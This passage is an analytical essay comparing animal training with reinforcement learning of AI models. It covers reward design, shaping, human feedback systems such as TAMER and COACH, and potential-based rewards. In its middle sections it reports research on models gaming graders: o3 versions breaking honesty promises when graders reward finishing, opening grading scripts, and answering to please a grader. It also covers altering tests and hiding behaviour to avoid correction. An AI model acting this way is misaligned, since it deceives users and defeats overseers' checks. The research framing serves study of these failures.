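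The old behavior can also return when the reward for the new one shrinks. In *Resurgence and alternative reinforcer magnitude* (2017), experimenters suppressed a behavior by giving six pellets for an alternative. The old behavior didn't return when they cut the reward to three pellets, but cutting it to one brought the behavior back as much as stopping the reward altogether. A trainer who plans to phase out a reward should therefore probably do it gradually, though the experiment compared only a few reward sizes.

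### The neutral pause

Even a sigh or a quick second chance after a mistake could reward an animal, especially one that works partly for attention. Marine mammal trainers try to avoid this with the least reinforcing scenario, or LRS. After an error, the trainer gives no reward, stays neutral for about three seconds, and then carries on, according to a Longreads article on killer whales.

Chuck Tompkins and Ted Turner, who explained Kelly the dolphin's habits by reinforcement, helped design the method. In a 2020 episode of the ZooLogic podcast, they present the pause as a break with traditional training, in which trainers said "no" when an animal made a mistake. ZooLogic reports that people now use it with hundreds of species. According to notes in Stale Cheerios' *Animal Training Lessons from the Aquatic World*, Ken Ramirez of the Shedd Aquarium also discussed it in a conference talk as an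 answer to the same dilemma. The Navy Marine Mammal Program's *Training* page describes a simpler policy of rewarding correct responses and ignoring incorrect ones.

The reasoning is sensible, but the evidence for it comes from trainers' experience rather than controlled comparisons. The pause also may not be neutral to the animal. If it follows every error and never a success, the animal can learn that the pause means no fish, and the pause may then act as a mild punishment. Samantha Berg, who trained killer whales at SeaWorld Orlando in the early 1990s, told Longreads that a trainer has to keep judging whether an animal is only mildly frustrated or has had too much. In a useful experiment, trainers would choose at random whether to pause after an error or give the next signal immediately, and would count later errors and signs of frustration.

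### What punishment does and does not suppress

Some of Skinner's earliest experiments persuaded him that punishment was ineffective. As Epstein recounts, mild punishment made rats press a lever less, but when it ended they pressed more, until their total number of presses was about the same as if Skinner had never punished them.

Later experiments showed that this isn't true of all punishment. Severe or prolonged punishment can have lasting effects, but it can also suppress much more than the trainer intended, and a strong enough shock can leave an animal withdrawn or even kill it.

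Punishment can also become a signal, and other signals can come to predict it. An animal may then stop the behavior only when it expects punishment. Suppose an owner scolds a dog whenever she finds it on the sofa. The dog may learn to stay off while she is at home and sleep there while she is out. This resembles handler cueing, because her presence has become the signal to stay off, and a test with her in the room wouldn't reveal that the dog still uses the sofa.

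Penalties work especially badly against behavior that the situation provokes, such as the rats' lever holding and the pigeons' pecking at a lit key.

Skinner also warned that a punished animal may attack whoever punishes it. This is a serious danger for a trainer in the water with a killer whale, and Kuczaj and Xitco give it as one reason why marine mammal trainers now rely on reinforcement alone. Their other reasons are that reinforcement works, that trainers grow attached to their animals, and that American law forbids causing marine mammals unnecessary discomfort. Only some of these reasons are about learning, so trainers might reasonably avoid punishment even if it were more effective than it is.

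### Balsam and Bondy against Epstein

In 1983 the psychologists Balsam and Bondy argued that reward, like punishment, has harmful side effects. Their paper, *The Negative Side Effects of Reward*, opens with a Dr. B., who praises a quiet student's comments, after which the student won't stop talking. In Epstein's summary of the argument, experiments had shown that reinforcement and punishment affect behavior symmetrically, so reinforcement should be expected to have harmful side effects as well, and the clinical literature contains examples.

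Epstein reasoned that if punishment weakens behavior and reward strengthens it, their side effects should also be opposites. Punishment makes an animal avoid the person who delivers it, so reward should make the animal approach that person. Punishment causes distress, so reward should cause pleasure. Epstein observed that reward often does both.

Epstein also argued that Balsam and Bondy had blamed reward for the faults of particular contingencies and schedules. One of their examples was that rats fed at fixed intervals drink far too much water. Epstein replied that the rats drink during the part of the interval when no food is available, so one might equally blame the lack of reward. Another example was that people interfere with rewards for others. If pupils earn tokens for staying in their seats and tokens are scarce, a pupil can protect the supply by provoking neighbors to misbehave.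 Epstein saw this as a second contingency that the teacher had set up without noticing.

Balsam and Bondy had also used the matching law to suggest that a lot of reward in therapy sessions might leave a patient listless outside them. Epstein objected that the law works well for choices available at the same time but poorly for situations that follow one another. One well-rewarded hour was very unlikely to make a patient listless for the other 167 hours of the week. As for Dr. B., he knew how to reinforce behavior but not how to shape it or teach a student when to speak. Epstein concluded that "some contingencies are better than others."

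Epstein's remaining objection was ethical. He argued that therapists should try reward before punishment, just as doctors try rest before surgery. He expected Balsam and Bondy to agree, but worried that their title would suggest otherwise. In *Reward induced response covariation*, Balsam and Bondy (1985) restated their case and answered his objections to their logic and title. The new title refers to changes in one behavior that accompany changes in another. Epstein had already accepted that rewarding one kind of behavior probably always affects others, so part of the dispute was over whether to call these effects side effects.

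Epstein has the better argument about exploitation. The pupil who provokes the neighbors and the dolphin that tears up paper are both responding to badly designed contingencies, and a better design could remove the incentive while still using rewards.

Epstein's argument works less well for drift. Pigeons whose pecks canceled their food would clearly have done better to wait, but many pecked anyway. Epstein counted approach to reward as a positive effect, yet here it was the problem. He did allow that a reinforcer can trigger behavior that interferes with learning, but called this a complication of its two roles. The owner of a pig that roots at coins has the same problem whatever it is called. Balsam and Bondy were right that reward can cause trouble of its own, even if their argument from symmetry was a poor way to show it.

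### Which failures each practice guards against

The table compares the practices with the three failures. It includes blinding and choosing an act that suits the species because they fill gaps left by the general practices.

| Practice | Exploitation | Instinctive drift | Handler cueing | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the standard in small steps | Little help | Little help | No help | Long experience and laboratory shaping, but little on the best step size |
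| Percentile schedule | Replaces the trainer's judgment, but an animal can keep the standard low | No help | Little help | A few successful experiments |
| Bridge | Helps reward the right act | No help, and the signal may provoke behavior of its own | No help | Strong for learned rewards, weak for use with variable schedules |
| Varied rewards and guaranteed food | May reduce the incentive | May help if the reward isn't food | No help | Mostly experience, plus one killer whale trained without food rewards |
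| Extinction | Works if the trainer controls the reward | Poor, since the act earns nothing extra | No help | Strong, with good data on bursts |
| Rewarding an alternative | Works while the alternative pays well | Helps if the act suits the species | No help | Experiments and clinical cases |
| Neutral pause | May avoid rewarding errors | No help | May give the animal less to read | Trainers' experience |
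| Punishment | Often temporary, or limited to where the animal expects it | Poor | May teach the animal to watch the person | Strong evidence of its limits |
| Act that suits the species | No help | Works if the trainer can accept a different act | No help | The Brelands' shows, without controls |
| Blinding | Helps only where the animal exploits a person's cues | No help | Works | Strong for Clever Hans, mixed for dogs |

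## Whether training a model resembles training an animal

The argument for applying animal trainers' methods to machine learning has three premises: consequences strengthen behavior in a model as they do in an animal, the gap between the contingency and the intended behavior produces the same failures in both, and the two kinds of training are similar enough in practice for a remedy developed on one to work on the other. AI researchers have argued at length over the first premise, although it sounds the safest because reinforcement learning took its name from psychology.

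### A reward that the model never receives

The essay *Models Don't "Get Reward"* argues that reward in reinforcement learning selects among behaviors and is not an incentive. People often explain reinforcement learning by comparing it to training a dog, which learns to sit on command because it likes biscuits and gets one when it sits. But a program never receives its reward. It makes a batch of attempts at a task, called episodes, and the training algorithm then uses their scores to adjust the program's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. The essay compares this to asking 100 dogs to sit, breeding the ones that do and killing the rest. Eventually there is a dog that sits on command, though no dog ever got a biscuit.

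A small calculation shows what the score does. Suppose a coding program alters the tests with probability *p* and otherwise writes honest code. Let *θ* be the log-odds of altering them, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). After an attempt that scores *r*, the simplest training rule changes *θ* by

*ηr*(1 − *p*) if the program altered the tests,

−*ηrp* if it wrote honest code,

where *η* is the learning rate. If *p* is 10 percent and *η* is 1, an alteration that scores 1 raises *p* to about 21 percent. An honest attempt that scores 1 lowers it to about 9 percent. The score appears only in the update, and the program's next attempt starts without any record of it.

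Readers of the essay replied that a dog's brain doesn't receive the biscuit either. The biscuit goes to the stomach, while signals from the tongue and nose change the brain, and those changes do roughly what the parameter update does. Another reader objected to the breeding comparison because a breeder doesn't need to know how a dog's brain produces sitting, whereas the training algorithm calculates how each parameter affected the result and adjusts a single network accordingly.

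Many algorithms also train a second component, called a value function or critic, to predict reward, and it often shares parameters with the policy. The essay's author replied that the policy still receives only information about its surroundings, but agreed that one design, the decision transformer, does take reward as an input.

The premise holds despite this dispute because it doesn't require the learner to receive or want anything. Psychologists define a reinforcer as anything that makes the behavior it follows more likely, and a high score does that during training.

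Extinction carries over less well, so rewarding an alternative is more important for a model than for a dog. When the biscuits stop, a dog gradually stops sitting. In the rule above, a score of zero changes nothing, so the program would go on altering tests at the same rate unless honest code earned something. Practical algorithms often subtract a baseline from the score, such as the average recent score, which makes worse-than-average attempts less likely. But if every attempt scores zero, the average soon falls to zero too, and altering tests stops becoming less likely. After training ends, developers usually leave the parameters fixed, so a lack of reward can no longer weaken the habit.

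### Whether a model comes to pursue reward

It matters whether training produces a habit or a desire for the reward. A dog that wants biscuits may look for a way into the tin rather than simply sitting as it was trained to.

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is not the optimization target. He meant that training strengthens whatever reasoning and habits led to reward and need not create a desire for reward itself. Ted Turner, the marine mammal trainer, took a similar view of Kelly the dolphin. The online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the pseudonymous writer gwern disagrees and holds that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Alex Turner has since conceded that language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen reasoning about reward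 from the start. He still doubts that ordinary training will produce a model that cares mainly about the reward signal.

The two views are compatible if selection can produce a model that responds to incentives. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, explains how this could happen. Training may strengthen a general tendency to work out what will score well more often than a trick such as hardcoding the answers to faulty tests, because the tendency earns reward on nearly all tasks and the trick only on some. The same pressure could favor related goals, such as being deployed, or a collection of separate habits that together score just as well. Redwood considers it far from certain that a model with any such goal will emerge. A reader of *Models Don't "Get Reward"* also pointed out that training won't necessarily find a model that would score well.

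A model that follows its developers and a model that follows its grader act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so behavior in ordinary training can't show which kind a model is. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, told the two apart by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader favored one style of code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy wrote in the style its documents said the grader favored, the model was following the grader.

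To check the method, the researchers first trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

Researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one task, the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

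| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so beliefs about the grader affected the later version far more. Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader's preferred coding style from 33 points to 86.

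This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model do what it expects the grader to reward. It doesn't show that these models value the score itself, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if it satisfies the grader only to protect some other goal. The o3 trend also varied between tasks, and the versions they tested were not the one OpenAI released.

Redwood's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares a model motivated by reward to a hungry dog. Hunger makes a dog more responsive to food, but this helps the trainer only while obeying is the dog's best way to get fed. If the trainer can't see the dog, or someone has spilled a bag of food nearby, a hungry dog is less helpful than a full one.

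### What plays the part of instinct

Models and animals clearly share the gap that leads to exploitation. In the game CoinRun, designers rewarded a program for reaching a coin that was always at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program still ran to the right. A reader of *Models Don't "Get Reward"* compared this to a dog that earns biscuits for putting its paw on the answer to a sum. If the answer in training is always 6, the dog learns to put its paw on 6.

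It is less obvious that models can drift, because drift requires something like an instinct. The best candidate is the set of tendencies a language model acquires in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of human writing. The model already has these tendencies when developers train it further on examples or with rewards, much as the Brelands' pigs already had instincts when their training began.

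The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calls pretraining "crappy evolution" in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. But he distrusts comparisons with animals. A zebra can run within minutes of birth because evolution built that ability in, while a language model starts by imitating documents. Patel objects that evolution mainly supplies a way of learning rather than knowledge, since three gigabytes of DNA can't specify every connection in a brain. Karpathy replies that pretraining provides both knowledge and the means to learn from a prompt.

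In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes points to another difference. When a model sees in pretraining that the next letter is "a", that observation directly makes it more likely to write "a" in that context. Animals have no such direct route from observing to acting. A raccoon can watch another raccoon wash a crayfish without learning to do it itself. A model can also pick up a tendency in pretraining just because it is common in the text, whereas an animal's instincts had to be useful to its ancestors. The model's tendencies may include cutting corners and flattering people as well as patient, honest work.

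Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, report something that looks like drift. Models trained toward a desired behavior tend to move back toward their pretrained behavior after further training on a small amount of other data. Performance on the desired behavior fell quickly at first, then leveled off near its pretrained level. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining data. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which summarizes the experiments, models that had received more of the desired training did better at first but deteriorated faster.

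Ji and colleagues explain this with an analogy to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, so the softer one stretches more. In their theory, the size of a dataset corresponds to stiffness. If a model has seen 1,000 times as much pretraining text as training data for the desired behavior, a little further training should damage its fit to that behavior roughly 1,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining text. The theory depends on simplifying assumptions about how the data are distributed and how models store them, so the factor of 1,000 is illustrative.

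The pigs returned to rooting while the Brelands were still rewarding them for depositing coins, whereas these models returned to old behavior after someone had trained them on something else. The models' return is closer to resurgence, in which an animal goes back to an earlier behavior when the reward for a newer one shrinks.

The simple training rule also has no equivalent of the tendency that made pigeons peck a lit key even when pecking lost them their food. If a pretrained habit lowers the score, training weakens it. A habit can persist if the model hardly ever does anything else. A model that produces the intended behavior once in 10,000 attempts will need about 10,000 attempts to get its first reward. But this is a shaping problem, because the habit is not replacing anything the model has learned.

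### Drift in the opposite direction

In machine learning, "language drift" is almost the reverse of instinctive drift. When developers train a language model only for success at a task, its language can move away from the human writing it started with. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) describes dialogue programs that slowly lost the grammar and meanings of ordinary language as they learned to complete tasks.

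Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied this in models that reason in writing and earn a reward if the final answer is correct. In one of their examples, a small model solving a problem about dog grooming confused the cost of the dog with the cost of the grooming. They measure drift by how badly a model predicts human language:

drift = average over prompts *x* of *D*(*P*(· | *x*) ‖ *π*(· | *x*)),

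where *P* is the distribution of human reasoning and answers, *π* is the model's, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two match and grows as human text becomes less likely under the model.

They proved that this kind of reward allows unlimited drift, because it scores only the answer, not the reasoning. Training a model to copy written examples limits drift, because the examples include the reasoning too. They also proved that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. This last result is of little use for judging how much drift is necessary in practice. The highest-scoring model always gives the most likely answer with complete certainty, and that counts as drift even if its reasoning remains readable. In experiments on tasks where training couldn't just draw out an ability the model already had, models drifted more under reinforcement learning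 than when they copied examples.

Language drift resembles the behavior of Skinner's fast-pecking pigeons more than that of the Brelands' pigs. The pigeons' pecks shrank because only closing the key counted. Similarly, only the model's answer counts in this training, so its reasoning can change in ways nobody asked for. Language drift also differs from instinct in how much it varies between individual learners. Pigeons trained to do different things developed much the same habits when food arrived on a timer. Sullivan and Koller found that separate training runs developed different linguistic habits even with the same starting model and data.

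Designers often hold a model close to its pretrained state on purpose. A common method subtracts a penalty from the reward when the trained model makes an answer much more likely than the original model did:

*r* − *β* ln(*π*(*y*) / *π*₀(*y*)).

Here *π*(*y*) and *π*₀(*y*) are the probabilities that the trained and original models give to answer *y*, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. With *β* at 0.1, an answer that training has made 100 times as likely loses about 0.46 from its score.

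Such methods have limits. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) reports that rewarding a program for natural-sounding language kept its sentences closer to normal but didn't preserve their meaning. Sullivan and Koller also cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that mixed English and Chinese. A penalty for switching languages made its output more readable but the model less successful. Still, designers want to keep most of what pretraining supplied, whereas the Brelands would not have rewarded their pigs for rooting.

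### Trials, memory and second chances

Even where a model fails in the same way as an animal, a trainer's remedy may depend on conditions that don't exist in machine learning. Park, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Hippocampus-Inspired Cognitive Architecture (HICA) for Operant Conditioning*, go further and argue that present reinforcement learning resembles evolution more than operant conditioning. Their first reason is that programs need enormous numbers of episodes. AlphaStar, which learned the video game StarCraft II, sometimes needed more than 200 years of play. Their second reason is that the resulting skills are brittle. A program that had mastered the Atari game Breakout failed when experimenters moved the paddle a few pixels.

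One proposed test is a virtual Skinner box. An agent first learns to live in a simulated world, and the experimenters then add something new, such as a lever that brings reward only when a light is on. The agent passes if it learns the new rule within about ten trials.

Park and colleagues are right about the number of trials, but that doesn't make training a form of evolution. Pope notes in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that each generation of animals performs billions of steps of learning, and what it learned is lost when it dies. In machine learning, a network keeps its changes from one update to the next, as an animal keeps what it learns during its life. Trained animals can be brittle, just as programs can. Clever Hans failed whenever his questioner didn't know the answer. Language models can also learn a new rule from a few examples in a prompt, though they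 normally lose it when the conversation ends.

The number of trials affects which loopholes a learner finds. Suppose a learner finds a particular loophole by chance once in 10,000 attempts. A dog that makes 2,000 attempts has about an 18 percent chance of finding it. A program that makes a million attempts will find it about 100 times by chance alone, and each reward will make the program more likely to use it again. An animal trainer can therefore use a slightly flawed rule for longer than a programmer can before the learner exploits it.

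A dog remembers yesterday's session, so it can be disappointed by a smaller reward or wary of a person who scolded it. A model typically begins each training episode with no record of earlier ones except the changes to its parameters. Much of what trainers do to keep an animal willing, such as ending on a success or varying the treats, therefore has no obvious purpose in training a model.

Programmers can also start again, whereas the Brelands couldn't return a pig to the eagerness of its first week. Byrnes says programmers usually train a program, watch what it does, switch it off if it does the wrong thing, change the reward and retrain. A boat in the racing game Coast Runners scored points by spinning in circles while on fire, and Byrnes suggests that its designers could add waypoints to the reward or remove the targets it was hitting. But he warns that this routine will fail once a program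 can plan well enough to foresee the correction and hide what it is doing.

Copying a model is as useful as rewinding it. Højmark and colleagues could give opposite beliefs to two copies of the same model, while nobody can make a second Kelly who has learned that large pieces of litter earn more. The Brelands' cases lacked control groups, but a developer can test a trainer's remedy by comparing copies of a model trained with and without it.

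### Which failures carry over

The analogy is strongest when the learner exploits the reward scheme. This requires only a rule that rewards the wrong thing and a learner that repeats what the rule rewards, whether or not it wants the reward. A program rewarded for each bug report could split one bug into ten reports, just as a dolphin tears a sheet of paper into scraps to get more rewards. The program might do this even more freely, because an extra report takes it no effort, unless the designer penalizes length.

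The resemblance is weakest for instinctive drift. Pretraining gives a model strong starting tendencies, which are worth knowing before choosing a task. But there is no good evidence that models abandon a well-rewarded act for a pretrained one while training continues to reward the first. Remedies based on an animal's appetite or its way of getting food are of little use for models.

A model may find an automatic grader's rules, much as an animal picks up cues from its handler's posture. Some o3 versions opened the grading script in up to a third of runs on tests designed to detect reward-seeking. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as a striking case, a user asked for an odd number and the model gave an even one because, according to a note in the file, the grader rewarded even numbers. Hiding the grader's rules from the model serves the same purpose as keeping the correct answer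 from a dog's handler.

Blinding is harder with a model, though, because it can learn how it is graded from text in its training data, as the invented documents showed. It may also recognize that it is being tested. When Højmark and colleagues put the conflict between grader and users directly into a prompt, one model gave the answer that favored the users because it expected that answer to earn the reward.

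## Experiments in which people reward learning programs

In some experiments a person rewards a program as a trainer rewards a dog. The early ones borrowed from animal training. In 2002 Kaplan and colleagues tried clicker training on a robotic dog. Blumberg and colleagues tried it on a simulated one, which learned sequences of actions and linked them to verbal cues. Neither group measured performance with an explicit score (Knox and Stone, 2009, *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*), so it is hard to say how well the method worked.

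Knox and Stone's system, TAMER, treats a person's feedback as a judgment of what the program has just done. It learns to predict how much approval each available action would get, then takes the one with the highest prediction. It doesn't count approval it might get later, because an attentive trainer considers where an action will lead before praising it.

TAMER corrects its prediction after each button press. If it predicted 0.2 for a move and the trainer gives 1, it raises the prediction part of the way toward 1. When the trainer doesn't press a button, TAMER leaves the prediction unchanged, since the trainer may have stopped watching. It therefore keeps a behavior after the praise stops, whereas a dog would lose it. Because people react slowly, TAMER also spreads the credit for each press over the actions of the last fraction of a second.

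A person's approval evidently helps a learning program most at the start. Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris, and by the third game it was clearing about 66 lines a game. A program that learned from the game's own score cleared about 5 at that stage and took 120 games to reach 50. Other methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they learned nothing in their first hundred games. Nineteen people also trained a simulated car to climb out of a valley, and the four without a computer science background did at least as well as the rest.

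*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to tasks with far more input variables. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020), 561 visitors to an Amsterdam science museum trained a program to play a version of Super Mario. The researchers found that a program could in principle learn from predictions based on the trainers' faces. Such a program would take cues from its trainer much as Clever Hans did from his questioners, except that its designers intend it to.

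People tend to give TAMER a lot of feedback early on and very little later. Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which Knox and colleagues built a program that performed worse whenever its trainer's feedback slowed. The trainers gave more feedback, but the program performed worse overall. A learner's behavior can thus influence how much a person rewards it, although in this case the experimenters had programmed the behavior and the learner had not acquired it through rewards.

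### Why praise can send a program in circles

Looking only at immediate approval protects TAMER from a common flaw in the way people give rewards. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the flaw with a dog called Fido. Fido's owner wants him to walk along a path into the house, so she gives him a biscuit for every step in the right direction. Fido learns the route if he takes each biscuit to mean that the step was correct. But if he wants as many biscuits as possible, he should walk back and forth along the path and never go in.

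A positive cycle is a loop that returns the learner to where it started with a net gain in reward. Similarly, a dolphin that tears one sheet of paper into many scraps is rewarded for progress without finishing any more of the job.

Whether a program falls into the loop depends on its discount factor, *γ*, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much it values later rewards. A biscuit one step in the future counts as *γ* biscuits, and one two steps in the future as *γ*². Suppose Fido is one step from the door, and each step toward it earns a biscuit while a step back earns nothing. Going in is worth 1 biscuit and ends the session. Stepping back and forward again forever is worth

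*γ* + *γ*³ + *γ*⁵ + … = *γ* / (1 − *γ*²).

When *γ* is 0.9, pacing is worth about 4.7 biscuits, so a reward-maximizing Fido stays outside. When *γ* is 0.5, pacing is worth only 0.67 biscuits, so he goes in. His choice changes when *γ* is about 0.62. TAMER in effect sets *γ* to 0, so a Fido using it would always go in.

Programmers who write the reward function themselves rarely set the discount factor, *γ*, below 0.9. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) reviews earlier work and shows that researchers who relied on human rewards had generally used lower values, a pattern nobody had pointed out. Knox and Stone then tested whether the lower values were necessary. People trained a simulated robot to cross a grid of 30 squares to a goal 19 moves away, using one key for approval and another for disapproval. The robot did best when *γ* was low, and its performance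 fell sharply as *γ* approached 1. About 87 percent of the trainers created positive cycles, loops of moves that earned the robot more approval than disapproval. At high values of *γ*, the robots that did well had trainers who gave the most negative feedback.

Most of the problem disappeared after a small change to the task: when the robot reached the goal, it went straight back to the start, and the program treated the session as one unbroken walk. If Fido's training worked this way, he would earn a biscuit at every step by repeatedly walking the whole route, but only one every two steps by pacing. In the experiment, performance with this change was generally high for any *γ* below 1.

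A far-sighted program also has an advantage over TAMER, whose trainer has to judge moves one by one. It can learn where the goal is and find another route if something blocks the usual one. Knox and Stone found some evidence of this advantage, but their repair worked well only when the program could calculate the consequences of its rewards almost perfectly. When it mainly updated its estimates for squares near its current position, as many algorithms do, the generous praise caused trouble again.

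### What people mean by a reward

Ho and colleagues asked why people create these loops. They recruited 40 people online and excluded one because of a technical error. Each of the others saw 24 cartoon dogs, one at a time, take a single step in a garden of nine tiles. The dogs were supposed to reach the house by the path and stay off the flowerbeds. After each step, the person chose a response on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock to a few delicious treats, with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

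The participants also said whether a dog would prefer certain mixtures of rewards and punishments to nothing. This let the researchers find positive cycles without assuming, for example, that a biscuit makes up for a shock. By their own judgments, 36 of the 39 participants had created at least one positive cycle. One loop ran up the path, across, and back through the flowerbeds to the start. If a scolding counts as −0.5 and praise as +0.5, this loop earned an average of +1.2.

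The feedback fell mostly into two patterns. Fifteen people rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones. Sixteen others seemed to judge the tile the dog landed on, and rewarded it for stepping onto the path even when it was walking away from the house. Perhaps they meant to teach the dog to stay on the path first and find the house later, which would be a form of shaping.

Ho and colleagues concluded that people use rewards mainly to communicate. Such a teacher expects the learner to work out which behavior she has in mind from everything she has praised and punished so far. Because praise and scolding are already forms of communication, the slider itself may have led people to use rewards this way, so the researchers repeated the experiment with two separate scales. One had only physical rewards and punishments, from a shock to a biscuit, and the other had only praise and scolding. The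 results hardly differed, with 36 of 40 people creating a cycle on the physical scale and 35 of 40 on the other.

Another explanation is that people do mean to reinforce but don't notice the loop. In these two experiments they never saw a dog walk in circles, because each dog took one step and disappeared. In later experiments, Ho and colleagues had people teach a single dog over time or train programs that learned from them, and they report the same strong bias toward communication throughout. That makes it less likely that people just missed the loop, though someone can also notice a circling dog and not know how to stop it.

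The distinction matters less to designers than the loops themselves. A program that adds up people's rewards will often find a way to earn them without finishing the task, whatever people meant by the rewards.

### A bonus that cancels around a loop

Fido's owner could break the loop by rewarding him only when he enters the house, or by punishing each step back enough to cancel the biscuit for the step forward. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out a general version of the second remedy in 1999. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on their paper, explains this remedy with a bicycle that has to reach a goal. The problem had occurred in a 1998 experiment, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving toward a goal but didn't punish it for driving away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 meters in radius around its starting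 point.

Potential-based shaping first gives every situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which is higher the closer the learner is to success. The bonus for moving from *s* to a new situation *s*′ is

*F* = *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

In Klassen's example there is no discounting, so *γ* is 1 and the bonus is the change in potential. The bicycle has four positions in a row, and the goal lies beyond the last one. Each step between positions gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. A naive designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step forward. The potential-based version assigns potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 to the four positions and 9 to the goal.

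| Movement | No bonus | 3 for each step forward | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step forward | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| One step back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Three steps forward and three back | −6 | +3 | −6 |
| From the first position straight to the goal | +97 | +106 | +106 |

With the naive bonus, every round trip gains 3, so the bicycle always scores higher by making another one before finishing. With the potential-based bonus, the three steps forward earn 9 and the three steps back lose 9, so the round trip still loses 6, as it did before the designer added any bonus. A direct ride still earns bonuses for moving forward.

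The potentials cancel in the same way along any route, because each is added on arrival and subtracted on departure. In any situation, the bonus therefore changes the long-run value of every action by the same amount, so the best action stays the best and a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. Methods for comparing reward functions can therefore remove such bonuses first, as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes.

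The result guarantees that the bonus doesn't change which policy is best, but a poor choice of potentials could still slow learning. The ideal potential of a situation is the total reward that the best policy would earn from there. The reward plus the bonus then averages zero for the best action and less for every worse one, so even a program that looks only one step ahead chooses correctly. But a designer who knew all those totals would have little need to train the program.

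People don't naturally give feedback in this form, because they would have to take back exactly as much for a step away from the goal as they gave for the step toward it. They might find it easier to rate how promising each situation looks and let the software calculate the differences. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* also distinguishes between rewarding a program for being in a good state and rewarding it for improvement.

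### Praise that depends on the learner

TAMER avoids positive cycles but assumes that a given action deserves the same feedback however well the program already performs. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this assumption with another virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. It could cut through the green squares, take a safe detour, or follow the shortest safe route. Each person watched a dog take one of these routes twice and gave feedback after every step. On the third walk, every dog took the detour.

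The researchers compared the feedback for the first step of that third walk, on a scale from −50 to 50, to see whether it depended on what the dog had done before. It did, and they went on to propose the advantage function as a model of such feedback:

*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*).

Here *Q* is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and then carries on as usual, and *V* is the total it can expect if it carries on as usual from the start. The advantage is therefore how much better the action is than the learner's usual behavior. Suppose, for example, that cutting through the green is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest safe route 10.

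| What the dog did on its first two walks | Advantage of taking the detour | Average feedback people gave |
|---|---|---|
| Cut through the green | +6 | +9.8 |
| Took the detour | 0 | −18.3 |
| Took the shortest safe route | −4 | −10.8 |

People approved of the detour only when it was an improvement on the dog's earlier behavior. This is good evidence against fixed feedback, because the step was identical in all three groups. It is weaker evidence for the advantage function. A dog that had always taken the detour had neither improved nor got worse, so its advantage was zero, but people clearly disapproved of it. They may have judged the dog against the goal they had been given as well as against its past behavior.

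MacGlashan and colleagues used the advantage function to design a learning program called COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. Positive feedback makes the program's recent actions more likely, negative feedback makes them less likely, and no feedback leaves their likelihood unchanged. If the feedback equals the advantage, COACH will settle on a policy that small changes can't improve. But a trainer would have to know the program's exact policy to give such feedback, and real trainers can only estimate it from what the program does.

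The researchers wanted COACH to accept strategies that animal trainers use. One is to praise an act less as it becomes reliable. If a good action is worth 10, the alternative is worth 0, and the program chooses the good action with probability *p*, the good action's advantage is 10(1 − *p*). It falls from 9 when *p* is 0.1 to 1 when *p* is 0.9. Another strategy is differential feedback, in which larger improvements earn more praise. A third is shaping, where the advantage of a halfway behavior turns negative once the learner usually does better. The standard therefore rises as the learner improves, as it does in a percentile schedule.

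TAMER can unlearn a correct behavior when the trainer rewards it less. The researchers trained a small wheeled robot to stay still whenever it saw a ball and to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. They gave many rapid rewards for staying, so TAMER learned to predict high reward for it. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed, received one reward, and then moved forward. If TAMER had predicted 4 for staying and 3 for moving, for instance, a single reward of 1 could have lowered the prediction for staying to 2.5, below the prediction for moving. The same reward would have made COACH more likely to stay, because in COACH any reward strengthens the action it follows.

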